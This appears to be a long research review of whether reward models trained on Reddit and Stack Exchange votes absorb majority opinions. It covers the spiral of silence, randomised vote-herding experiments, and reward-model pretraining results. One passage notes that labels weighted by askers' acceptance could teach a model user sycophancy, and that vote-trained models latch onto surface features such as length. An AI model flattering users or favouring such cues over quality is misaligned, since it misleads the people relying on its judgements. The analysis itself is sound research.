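A forum's data contain only the opinions people posted. According to a theory called the spiral of silence, people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look even rarer, which discourages others who share it. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, tested this on members of political subreddits. GPT-4 generated contentious topics, such as affirmative action and military spending, with two opposing views on each, and active members checked that the topics suited the forums.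 Participants then chose the view they held and judged whether most members shared it. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to post it if nobody else had. The final sample had 439 responses from 58 people about twelve subreddits.

When participants thought they were in the minority, they rated their likelihood of posting as neutral or lower in 72.1% of responses. That figure overstates the effect of being in the minority, since many people rarely post anything. Participants were likely to post 27.9% of the views they thought were in the minority. For views they thought the majority shared, the paper gives this figure as 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another. Being in the minority therefore accounts for roughly 19 to 25 of the 72.1 percentage points. Participants were also predicting what they would do in an imagined thread, and they may behave differently in a real one.

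Suppose the tenants' forum had 100 members who behaved this way, with 60 in favour of a rent cap and 40 opposed. At the survey's rates, about 30 supporters and 11 opponents would post, so opponents would write just over a quarter of the comments. Among randomly drawn pairs of comments, the share in which both opposed the cap would fall from 16% to about 7%. A reward model would then have few chances to learn what separates a good argument against the cap from a bad one. An argument that nobody posts never enters a preference pair, so soft-label methods cannot recover it by keeping the full vote count.

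It is harder to predict whether silence makes a reward model more conformist, because silence also changes which members of the minority post. Zhao and colleagues found that people who agreed more strongly with a view were more willing to post it. If the remaining dissenters are the angriest, voters may downvote them for their tone, and the model could learn to associate their opinion with a low score. If they have the best arguments, the minority view might score higher than it would if everyone posted.

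People may also hold back upvotes when they think their view is in the minority. Participants rated their likelihood of upvoting a comment that expressed their own view at 5.63 when they thought the majority shared it and 4.93 when they didn't. They were likely to upvote 83.0% of majority views and 65.4% of minority ones. In the forum of 100 members, this would give the side with 60% of the members about 66% of the upvotes. But the evidence is weak, because the difference in ratings shrank to 0.22 points after statistical controls, which could be chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

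Zhao and colleagues also compared the content shared on r/politics with its members' politics. They classed 74.4% of the content as liberal, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. Silence among conservatives could explain the difference, but so could the way the study classified content. The forum accepts only links to approved news outlets, and the researchers judged each link by the leaning of its source. In the ratings that Efstratiou used, eight of the twelve most-visited American news sites leaned left and only one leaned right, so even a conservative sharing a news story would often have linked to a left-leaning site.

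Some forums exclude dissenters. Under its rules, r/The_Donald was for "Trump Supporters Only", and moderators would remove dissenting users. Pairs drawn from such a forum would contain almost no opposing comments, however its members voted. On the subreddits in the survey, moderators removed between 16.0% and 41.5% of submissions, and people were less willing to post minority views where the removal rate was higher. The removals may have discouraged them, or the removals and the reluctance may both reflect a less tolerant community.

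It is less certain whether downvotes also silence people. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun discussions on Reddit, argues that downvotes can start a spiral of silence. Efstratiou followed 76,800 users of r/changemyview through 2018 and found no sign that downvotes drove them away in the short term. Users were very slightly more likely to stay in the same forum after three downvoted comments in a row than after three upvoted ones. However, these users had chosen to argue with strangers, and someone can stay on a forum while avoiding the subject that drew the downvotes.

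### Tone, clarity and other reasons to vote

A downvote can mean many things besides disagreement. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) lists a non-conforming viewpoint as one of several possible causes. Comments also lose votes because they are off topic or low effort, because a newcomer did not know the rules, or because members of a hostile subreddit came to vote them down. *Something's Brewing!* (2019) adds that the meaning of a vote may vary between communities and even between users.

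A community's stated rules don't reliably show what its votes mean. Members of r/unpopularopinion are supposed to upvote opinions that really are unpopular, which should reverse the usual penalty for dissent. But some members interviewed for *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) voted as they would anywhere else on Reddit, and one had not known about the rule. Many used the redesigned site or the mobile app, neither of which displayed the reminder about it. One member complained that people were not upvoting "what is truly an unpopular opinion". If these interviews are typical, even directly telling members to reward dissent only partly works.

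Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, measured how strongly wording is related to a post's score, using 11 million posts from 100 subreddits in 2020. They compared posts in the top quarter of scores with posts in the bottom half from the same subreddit and day, controlling for the author's earlier activity and scores. On a scale from narrow requests for help to invitations to broad discussion, each standard deviation toward broad discussion was associated with about 43% higher odds of a high score. An equivalent increase in readability was associated with about 40% higher odds, and a higher share of questions with about 30% lower odds. Toxic language was associated with 5% lower odds, and newcomers had 6% lower odds than established users.

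Two of the smaller results relate more closely to conformity. Words of assent, such as "agree" and "OK", raised the odds by 2%, and tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", lowered them by 3%. Neither result shows that voters reward the majority's opinion, because the researchers did not measure which side a post took, and a post can contain the word "agree" while disagreeing with everyone in the forum. They also studied posts, whereas preference pairs usually come from the replies to a post. Their estimates are causal only if no omitted factor affects both the wording and the votes, and they acknowledge that this cannot be tested.

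The results do suggest how style could be mistaken for opinion. If members who hold the minority view hedge more because they expect disagreement, or are more often new to the forum, their comments would lose votes even if every voter ignored the opinion. A reward model that judged style imperfectly might then use the opinion as a proxy for style and score the opinion lower. Timing could have the same effect, because later comments in Mellody's data tended to score lower than earlier ones on the same post, which would favor whichever side commented first.

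### Where answers can be checked

The subreddit r/AskHistorians aims to give accurate accounts of historical events. According to Efstratiou, its moderators have told interviewers that visitors mostly upvote comments that seem attractive and match their biases, while more accurate comments often get fewer votes. The moderators know the subject and see many answers, but this is their impression and isn't based on a count of votes.

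Programming answers allow a firmer test. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, checked Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code against a list of known faults, such as accepting any certificate a server presents, which removes the program's protection against impostors. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and 45% of the accepted answers they examined were insecure.

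Much of that difference may arise because more people saw the insecure answers. Their threads averaged 36,508 views, against 18,713 for threads with secure answers. Dividing average score by average views is a crude correction, but it still leaves the insecure answers ahead, with about 0.38 net votes per thousand views against 0.27. The averages also compare answers across different threads, so they do not show whether insecure answers outscore secure ones to the same question.

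Opinion probably had little to do with the votes for insecure code. Code that accepts every certificate makes an error message disappear at once, so a programmer who tries it has good reason to like it. Only voters who know about security would see the danger. Most voters couldn't judge the code's security, so their votes were poor evidence of quality, and a reward model could learn the same mistake from them without any conformity to a prevailing view. Among the insecure answers studied in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), those with a security warning scored significantly higher than those without one. Voters may have valued the warning, or popular answers may have been more likely to attract one.

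When voters can't judge an answer themselves, they may rely on cues that are easier to see. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that the important predictors of the next vote were an answer's position on the page, its share of all the words written in reply to the question, and whether the asker had accepted it. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker accepted it than before, although the text was the same. Askers and voters on Stack Exchange therefore agree partly because voters follow the asker.

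These cues predicted votes better as the number of answers grew. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people may stop reading every answer when there are many, but they acknowledge that late voters may simply differ from early ones. Position on the page is also hard to interpret because Stack Exchange lists the highest-scoring answers first by default. An answer near the top may attract votes because of where it is or because it was better to begin with. Records of past votes cannot fully separate these explanations, but an experiment that assigns the first vote at random can.

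## What randomised vote experiments show

When an experimenter gives the first vote at random, the comments that receive it have, on average, the same quality and mix of opinions as those that don't, so any later difference in scores beyond chance must come from the vote. Herding means voting that follows earlier visible votes rather than the voter's own judgement.

### One artificial vote on a news site

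Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a randomised vote experiment on a news site that they did not name (*Social influence bias*, *Science*, 2013). The site closely resembled Reddit, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. Between December 2010 and May 2011, the researchers took 101,281 new comments and, at random, gave 4,049 an upvote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942 a downvote and left 95,290 alone. The site's users, who did not know about the experiment, then cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

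The first person to view an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to view an untreated one. The upvoted comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. The average effect was small in absolute terms, because the comments received about three votes each and a 25% rise probably amounted to less than one net vote.

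The artificial upvote could have worked by attracting a different kind of voter or by changing how the same people judged the comment. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team could compare the two because it observed the same users many times. Comments with artificial votes drew more voting overall, but the team found little evidence that they drew different types of people. The share of upvotes did change within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions of the comment.

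The researchers' downvotes led some users to downvote the comment too, but led others to upvote it, apparently to correct a vote they thought unfair. The two reactions cancelled out, so the final ratings were about the same as if the researchers had done nothing. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that the correcting votes came from "friends", and he asked whether the positive bias was specific to the site.

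The effect of upvotes also depended on the topic. The researchers found herding on comments about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on economics, information technology, general news or "fun". Aral suspected that people herd more on matters of opinion, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*. That might explain politics, but what counts as fun is surely at least as subjective as business. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect in some topics, because its 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over seven of them, an average of fewer than 600 each. The result for politics matters most here, because a reward model trained on votes would be most likely to pick up a political lean from political threads.

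### The same idea on Reddit

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit posts from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program found the newest post on the site and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal probability. It voted either at once or after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the researchers recorded the post's score and subtracted their own vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, by Glenski and Weninger, describes a parallel experiment in which the program chose the newest comment on the first post in Reddit's "rising" list.

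| Experiment | Items | How the site ordered them | Average final score after one upvote | Average final score after one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News site comments | 101,281 | By time | 25% higher | No net change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | By votes and time | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | By votes | No significant change | 37% lower |

In all three experiments, one arbitrary vote could change later scores, but the kind of vote that did so differed. Glenski and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the reason was unclear. A year later, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* attributed the difference mostly to how the sites order their content. An upvote moves a Reddit post up the page, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. In a large thread, a single downvote may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default. The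 news site listed comments by time, so a vote there could influence readers' opinions but not move the comment.

This explanation is plausible but came after the results. Glenski and Weninger did not record each comment's position on the page or vary the ordering. They cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that did vary it. When items were ranked by popularity, small early differences in votes led to inconsistent final scores, while random ordering gave the least biased ratings.

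A few very popular items dominate the averages in the table, so the averages also exaggerate how often one vote would change the winner of a preference pair. The median Reddit post finished with a score of 2 whether or not it got the extra upvote, although a downvote lowered the median to 1. The upvote had more effect at the top of the score range, making a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

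Glenski and Weninger also compared the full distributions of scores. At every score, the share of downvoted comments at or below it was within about 5 percentage points of the control group's share. A downvoted comment would therefore lose to a randomly chosen control comment at most 55% of the time, counting a tie as half a loss, even though the average score fell by 37%. By the same reasoning, an upvoted comment would win at most 56% of the time. Tests on the distributions detected a small rise for upvoted comments that did not show up in the average. Comments in one thread share an audience, so a single vote might matter more between them than between comments from all over Reddit.

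The comment experiment also has an unexplained imbalance. Equal odds should have put about 32,200 comments in each group, but the upvoted group had 35,704 and the control group only 28,952, a difference far too large to be chance. If comments dropped out of the data for reasons connected with their scores, the groups were no longer comparable. The post experiment is therefore more reliable, because its groups were nearly equal. The paper's introduction also gives the number of comments as 128,316, a total that counts the downvoted comments twice.

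An upvote that arrived an hour after a comment appeared had no clear effect, but a late vote affected posts almost as strongly as an immediate one. Glenski and Weninger did not compare political forums with others, so the Reddit experiments don't test the news site's result for politics. They did find that effects varied by forum. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts, 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes and 21.6% a significant effect of downvotes, but only 5.4% showed both.

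### How one vote flips a label

Suppose two comments on the tenants' forum discuss a rent cap, one supporting it and one opposing it. Without intervention, the supporting comment would get 6 upvotes and 3 downvotes, a net score of 3. The opposing comment would get 5 upvotes and 3 downvotes, a net score of 2, so the supporting comment would get the label.

Now suppose someone upvotes the opposing comment by mistake a minute after it appears. That vote alone ties the scores and removes the pair. If it also leads a later reader who would otherwise have scrolled past to upvote the comment, the opposing comment finishes with 4 net votes and wins the label, although neither text has changed.

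A wide gap between two scores is much harder to reverse. The two answers in the report's first example had 42 and 7 net votes, and a 25% increase would raise the lower score only to about 9. But close pairs are probably common, since at least half of the posts in the Reddit experiment finished with a score of 2 or less and most comments never received a vote. Developers could avoid many of these reversals by dropping pairs with a small gap, but they would lose data.

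If stray votes favour both sides equally often, the flipped labels are only noise. They narrow the gap between the reward model's scores for better and worse answers, but they don't bias it toward either side's opinion.

### When copying magnifies agreement

Agreement voting depends on which opinion a comment expresses, whereas people who herd would copy the first vote whichever side it favoured. Herding therefore produces a slant only when the early votes already lean one way.

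An invented example shows when it would strengthen such a lean. Suppose 100 people vote on two equally good comments, and each person upvotes one and downvotes the other. 60% of the community supports view A, and the first nine voters choose the comment they agree with. The table gives the share of labels that the comment for view A would win over many such threads, excluding ties.

| How the other 91 people vote | Labels won by view A |
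|---|---|
| For the opinion they hold | 98% |
| At random, because they have no opinion and see no difference in quality | 58% |
| For whichever comment is ahead after nine votes | 73% |

Herding magnifies the effect of agreement voting when later voters have no opinion of their own, because they copy the early voters' preference instead of diluting it with random votes. When later voters do have opinions, herding reduces the majority's share of labels from 98% to 73%, because only nine people's opinions then decide the label.

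The first voters may also agree with each other more than the rest of the community does, for example if a forum's regulars read new comments first. Suppose 80% of the regulars hold view A, the first nine voters are a random sample of them, and everyone else copies the majority of those nine. A would then win 98% of the labels, even if most later readers privately preferred B, and the reward model would learn the regulars' opinion instead of the community's.

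Real voters copy far less than this. On the news site, an artificial upvote made the next upvote 32% more likely. Users there also corrected downvotes, which would help protect a dissenting comment from one hostile reader. On Reddit, where a downvote can make a comment less visible, the same reader might do more lasting damage.

Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, where people also seem likely to upvote comments they agree with, so both effects could occur in the same threads. But they did not separate comments that expressed the majority's opinion from those that opposed it. An early upvote might help the majority's comments more, because later readers are more willing to believe those comments deserve it, or it might help both kinds equally. None of these researchers trained a reward model on the resulting scores, so they did not measure how much of the herding a model would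 learn.

### Votes and who writes next

Votes could also affect a dataset by changing who keeps writing. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in six private subreddits. They randomly assigned participants to groups where members were offered $2 for each day they posted a serious comment, were reminded to stay civil, or received neither. The payments spread participation more evenly, while the reminders had no detectable effect.

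In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to comment more the next day. The researchers did not randomise the votes, so although the upvotes may have encouraged these participants, people who enjoy writing and do it well may also collect upvotes and carry on regardless. If upvotes do encourage people, and people upvote comments they agree with, those who hold the majority view would get the most encouragement and write a growing share of the comments.

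However, the study also found that, among participants who commented at all, those who saw a greater distance between their own views and the group's wrote more. This seems to conflict with the survey evidence that people keep minority views to themselves, although both could be true if many dissenters say nothing and the few who speak say a lot. The groups in the experiment mostly contained people with similar opinions, so it is not a strong test of how outnumbered members behave.

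Evidence on downvotes is observational. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Deolankar, Fong and Sriram, who followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. The researchers compared karma losses of the same size that differed in how noticeable they were. For example, a fall in total karma from 101 to 99 changes the first digit, while a fall from 102 to 100 doesn't. They used this method because users with controversial opinions may both post more and attract more downvotes, so comparing heavily downvoted users with others would be misleading.

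Users posted more after the noticeable losses, and they kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them. Fong thinks they were trying to recover their karma, since the extra posting continued until their karma had returned to its earlier level. The comparison is valid only if users on either side of a round number are otherwise alike. It also measures the effect of noticing a loss, which may differ from the effect of the downvotes themselves. *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting* likewise found no sign that downvotes suppress discussion on Reddit, since removing the button there reduced commenting.

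However, a user who wants to regain karma could do so by posting what the community already likes, which would add to the majority's share of the data. Deolankar and colleagues also found that when a strongly worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to write more mildly the next time they raised the same topic. If such users keep their opinions and change only their tone, a reward model would have a better chance of learning that voters disliked the wording and not the view. But the researchers measured how intense the language was, and milder language could come either from a dissenter who had become more polite or from one who had begun to conform.

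## Reward models trained on Stack Exchange and mixed forum votes

Anthropic in 2021 and Alibaba in 2025 trained reward models on millions of pairs labelled mostly by Stack Exchange votes. Both wanted a better general-purpose reward model, and neither checked which opinions its models favoured. Their results are still relevant to majority conformity because they show which features of a text a model learns from votes and how well what it learns persists through later training.

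### Preference model pretraining at Anthropic

Askell and colleagues added a stage of training on public data between a language model's ordinary training on text and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They called this stage "preference model pretraining."

Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million of the public pairs. The team scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted it. Two answers could form a pair only if their scores differed. Answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them. An accepted answer with 11 upvotes scores 5 and ranks above an unaccepted one with 20, which scores 4. Acceptance therefore raised a score about as much as doubling the votes, and some labels reflect the asker's judgement more than the crowd's. A model trained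 on these labels could learn a little user sycophancy along with any majority conformity.

Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit. Each pair was the same thread with two different final comments, and the comment with more upvotes was labeled as better. The team used 50 subreddits that it believed had the best data. These include r/changemyview, r/philosophy and r/relationship_advice, where people argue about values, but no subreddit devoted to politics. The remaining 1.4 million pairs don't use votes and instead compare Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. In the combined dataset, about 70% of the pairs came from Stack Exchange and 13% from Reddit, so few of the labels probably came from political disputes.

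The team tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tests covered judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event, and five sets of ethics questions. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but by less.

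These gains depended on a second training task. Models trained only to predict which text had won usually did worse after fine-tuning than models that had skipped the extra stage. Performance improved when the models were also trained to predict the words of the winning text. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference task alone teaches trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain words. If they are right, training on votes does little to teach a model the reason for a vote when an easier clue predicts the winner. An answer's opinion could be such a clue on a divided forum, but the team did not look for this.

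### Which forum's votes transfer best

In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University studied how the benefits grow with the number of votes, which Anthropic's team had not done. They first compared the forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the resulting reward model preferred the correct or human-chosen response. Guessing would give about 50%.

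| Source of the votes | Choices by Chatbot Arena users | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

Reward models trained on Reddit votes were barely better than guessing at predicting what Chatbot Arena users would choose. Differences on that test matter more than they seem to, because users often disagree and even Athene-70B, a reward model ten times the size, reached only 66.4%. Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange for the rest of the project because it did best overall. The choice probably also reduced the number of opinion-based votes in the data, although that was not their reason.

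The filtered Quora data suggest that the gap between forums comes partly from votes cast for reasons the benchmarks don't reward. The team dropped every pair in which an existing reward model scored the answer with fewer votes higher. This brought Quora up to the level of Stack Exchange, where filtering made little difference. Quora's discarded pairs may include many of the popular joke answers that its engineering manager described.

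Wang and colleagues nevertheless decided against filtering. They trained models on discarded Stack Exchange pairs and found that these models learned nearly the opposite preferences. On RewardBench, one preferred the right response only 15.8% of the time, so reversing its choices would have given 84.2%. They argue that the discarded votes express genuine human preferences and that a model should learn what they have in common with the other votes. But the reversal is weak evidence for this, because pairs selected for contradicting a reward model will tend to teach the opposite of its preferences even if the votes were careless.

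Their other objection is more convincing. Filtering makes the new model copy the old model's preferences. If the old model had a political slant, filtering could replace the forum's slant on some topics with the old model's.

The team also checked whether close votes make bad labels. Models trained on pairs separated by one or two votes predicted Chatbot Arena choices as well as models trained on pairs separated by 11 or more (63.1% and 62.5%). On two standard tests, they did worse on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but better on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). A stray early vote can easily reverse a close pair, so these results suggest that such reversals mostly add noise, which a model can average out over many pairs. The results don't show whether models learn the same opinions from close and lopsided votes.

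### What fifteen million pairs improved

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote, so acceptance had much less influence than in Anthropic's data. They trained each model on each pair once and tracked its loss on twelve test sets during training.

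Some of the tests were adversarial, with many answers meant to fool a reward model, such as fluent ones that were off topic, incomplete or wrong about one fact. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more data, whatever the model's size. This is good evidence that training on votes does more than make reward models favor answers that sound good.

Model size mattered more on the six objective tests, which covered code, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all six.

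Millions of additional votes did not bring models of any size closer to the subjective preferences of people outside the forum. The team compared the models with the choices of Chatbot Arena users, of trained annotators who had written guidelines (the HelpSteer2 dataset), and of GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose. This result is the most relevant to contested questions, which also have no correct answer to check against.

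*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from different data. Its researchers trained a reward model on almost all popular open preference datasets combined, and it did worse than one trained on their own curated selection. They concluded that simply accumulating preference pairs does not work. But those datasets were not mainly forum votes, and the finding does not contradict WorldPM's gains on adversarial and objective tests.

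### Does style explain the subjective results?

Wang and colleagues' main explanation for the flat subjective results is style. Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. WorldPM relied less on these features as it trained, so its choices could have matched theirs less often even as its assessment of content improved.

To test this, the team fitted a formula that predicted each choice from the gap between the reward model's scores and the difference in style between the responses. Style meant length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. With style accounted for, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena choices, as expected under this explanation, but it still did slightly worse on GPT-4's choices.

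But if this explanation is right, more training data should also help once style is accounted for, and it didn't. The team calls this an open question. Accounting for style hardly changed the HelpSteer2 results, presumably because the annotators had followed strict guidelines, yet more votes did not improve the models there either. Style therefore seems to explain part of the difference between model sizes but not why more votes didn't help.

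Careless or inconsistent raters may also be part of the explanation, since no model can predict random choices, but they can't be all of it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 ordinary preference pairs, with no forum stage, predicted 65.5% of Chatbot Arena choices, compared with 62.8% for the one trained on the same number of Stack Exchange pairs. The users' choices therefore contain some pattern that the second model did not learn from forum votes. It might concern tone, the amount of explanation or how users expect a chatbot to write. It might also include opinions on which forum members and chat users differ, but WorldPM's tests can't show this.

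Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled only for length and formatting. They say other influences, including emotional preferences and cultural tendencies, remain hard to capture. A community's political opinions would be another uncontrolled influence.

### Why the models learned length first

Longer answers usually get more votes on Stack Exchange, perhaps because their writers put in more effort. Wang and colleagues divided held-out pairs into those where the longer answer had won and those where the shorter one had. Very early in training, the model classified 82% of the first group correctly but only 57% of the second. As it saw more data, its accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second.

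The team's explanation is that the model first learns the pattern that fits most pairs. Preferring longer answers gives the right label whenever the longer answer won, but the wrong label for the other pairs. To reduce the loss further, the model has to find features that predict the winner in both groups, such as whether the answer is correct.

The majority and minority in this result are groups of answer pairs, not voters, divided by whether the longer or the shorter answer won. The pairs were not sorted by opinion, so a short answer that beat a long one may have stated what everyone on the site already believed. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned the majority's view first and the minority's later.

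By analogy, the result could support either a hopeful or a worrying prediction about opinion. If good minority-view answers often beat bad majority-view ones, these pairs would work like the short winners and force the model to learn from something other than the opinion. The model would have far fewer such examples if the majority view won nearly every contest between equally good answers, as it does in the simple theory of large threads.

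Even in the hopeful case, the model might still be slanted. The team found that length was positively correlated with the votes and more strongly correlated with the model's choices. Training reduced the correlation with the model's choices but left it above the correlation with the votes, so it corrected some of the model's exaggeration of voters' preference for length. If opinion followed the same course, training would bring the model's slant closer to the forum's without removing it.

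### What the mathematics votes can show

In WorldPM, a reward model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well on general tests as one trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange. Mathematical answers rarely take a political side, so the model's performance can't have depended much on the voters' politics. A developer worried about slant could apparently train on mathematics votes alone and lose little on these tests.

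Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic" because models trained on votes about different subjects got similar test scores. The results don't support this conclusion, since none of the benchmarks tests political opinion. Two models with the same scores could still differ on rent caps, with one rating the tenants' answer higher and the other the landlords'.

The gains also may not come from human preferences. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* describes reward models trained without human labels. They learned by comparing possible continuations of web documents, mostly about mathematics, and still improved steadily on RewardBench. Training on mathematical text may therefore teach a model to recognise a coherent answer, whether or not anyone voted on it. The votes probably contributed something to WorldPM, but this result does not show how much.

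Accuracy on the votes themselves needs similar caution. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes a model that predicts votes on the same mathematics site, and warns that such a model may rely partly on memorization. Popular answers appear on more web pages, so the underlying language model may have been trained on many copies of them. Memorization could also explain part of WorldPM's accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs, but it is a less likely explanation for its results on newly written chatbot responses.

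If WorldPM learned political opinions from votes, it probably learned them from a small part of the data. Stack Exchange has sites about politics, philosophy and several religions, but WorldPM's appendices do not report how many pairs came from them. The data is divided into Stack Overflow, the mathematics site and everything else, and the last group covers more than 170 sites with relatively few questions each. The training examples in the appendices are about freelancing, physics, typesetting and mathematics.

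Even if only one pair in a hundred involved a political or moral dispute, the dataset would contain 150,000 such pairs. At one in a thousand, it would contain 15,000, about twice as many pairs as in all of HelpSteer2, a dataset developers use to train reward models. But Stack Exchange long closed questions that were mainly a matter of opinion, so many answers on its politics site may have earned votes for explaining how a law works. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the size of any slant, and measuring the slant would require a test with political statements.

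### What upvotes alone leave out

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, report much worse results from training on upvotes. They gathered 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and required each to have at least one pair of answers in which one had at least 30% more upvotes than the other. They also used pairs with closer votes from the posts that qualified. They trained the model to score the two answers further apart when the ratio of votes was larger, which kept some of the information lost by labeling only a winner and a loser.

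When tested on pairs of AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, the model agreed with the majority of human judges only 38.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The judges preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's in 94% of comparisons, but the model agreed with them in only 28%.

A model that does worse than chance has learned something that favors the wrong answers. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to noise in the votes, the unfamiliar style of AI-written text and a lack of bad answers in the training data. Even an unpopular answer on Stack Exchange usually addresses the question, so a model trained only on votes has little chance to learn that an irrelevant answer is worse.

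To address this, they wrote principles for a good answer and built pairs that illustrate each one. For relevance, they paired an answer with one taken from a different but related question. For truthfulness, they had a language model insert believable errors into a good answer. Other pairs rewarded the use of relevant evidence. With all the principles included, agreement with the judges rose to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

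The principle of thoroughness is indirectly relevant to minority views. Rosset and colleagues had a language model merge the two most upvoted answers to a question, reasoning that two good answers together cover more perspectives than one. The upvote-only model scored the merged answer above the top original in just 25.7% of cases. This might mean that training on votes leads a model to favour one popular view over a broader answer, which would be the opposite of the theoretical prediction that votes can favour a compromise. But the model also gave low scores to other AI-written text, and both original answers were popular, so the merged answer did not necessarily include a minority view.

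The model's small size, about 220 million parameters, may also partly explain the weak result. The WorldPM model that reached 62.8% on Chatbot Arena choices had 7 billion, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests and training methods also differed. Still, WorldPM's smallest model learned little about objective quality from millions of votes, which suggests that small models are more likely to rely on surface features. The slant of a small vote-trained model might therefore be a poor predictor of the slant of a large one.

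### Whether a lean would survive fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a reward model on other data after training it on votes. In the *WorldPM-72B* model card, Qwen recommends fine-tuning the model for each task. Qwen released the version trained only on forum votes and three versions fine-tuned on other preference data. Other researchers have used the fine-tuned versions, and *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for example, uses one as a leading baseline. A political lean learned from votes would matter more in practice if it persisted after fine-tuning.

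Askell and colleagues found signs that what a model learns from forum votes can persist and interfere with later fine-tuning. They used the public pairs to train models either to rank answers against each other or to label each answer good or bad. Labeling led to accuracy about 5 percentage points higher after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points higher after 5,000. The researchers think a detailed ranking learned from votes often conflicts with the ranking the new data require, so the model has to unlearn it.

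One experiment tested this idea with 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more slowly they learned the correct one, and beyond a certain point they would have done better with no earlier training. The experiment didn't involve opinions, but it shows how an earlier preference can slow the learning of a conflicting one. It also suggests that enough new data can overcome the earlier preference if the data contradict it.

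The forum stage also loses influence in WorldPM's results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models with and without that stage. The table gives the percentage-point advantage of the models that had it, after accounting for style.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Approximate pairs | Chatbot Arena choices | Judging code | Detecting flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | +1.9 | +8.6 | +6.6 |
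| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | +1.8 | +2.9 | +0.8 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.4 |

The advantage shrinks from the smallest dataset to the largest, and in the last column it disappears. The datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause. In the other two columns, the model kept some of its gain from the forum even after training on 800,000 new pairs.

A political lean might fade more slowly than these advantages. Fine-tuning data contain many examples of good and bad code, so models learn similar things about code with or without the forum stage. But few of the fine-tuning pairs may compare one political opinion with another. If so, training would do little to directly change how the model scores opinions, and a lean could survive. It could still fade as the weights change for other reasons.

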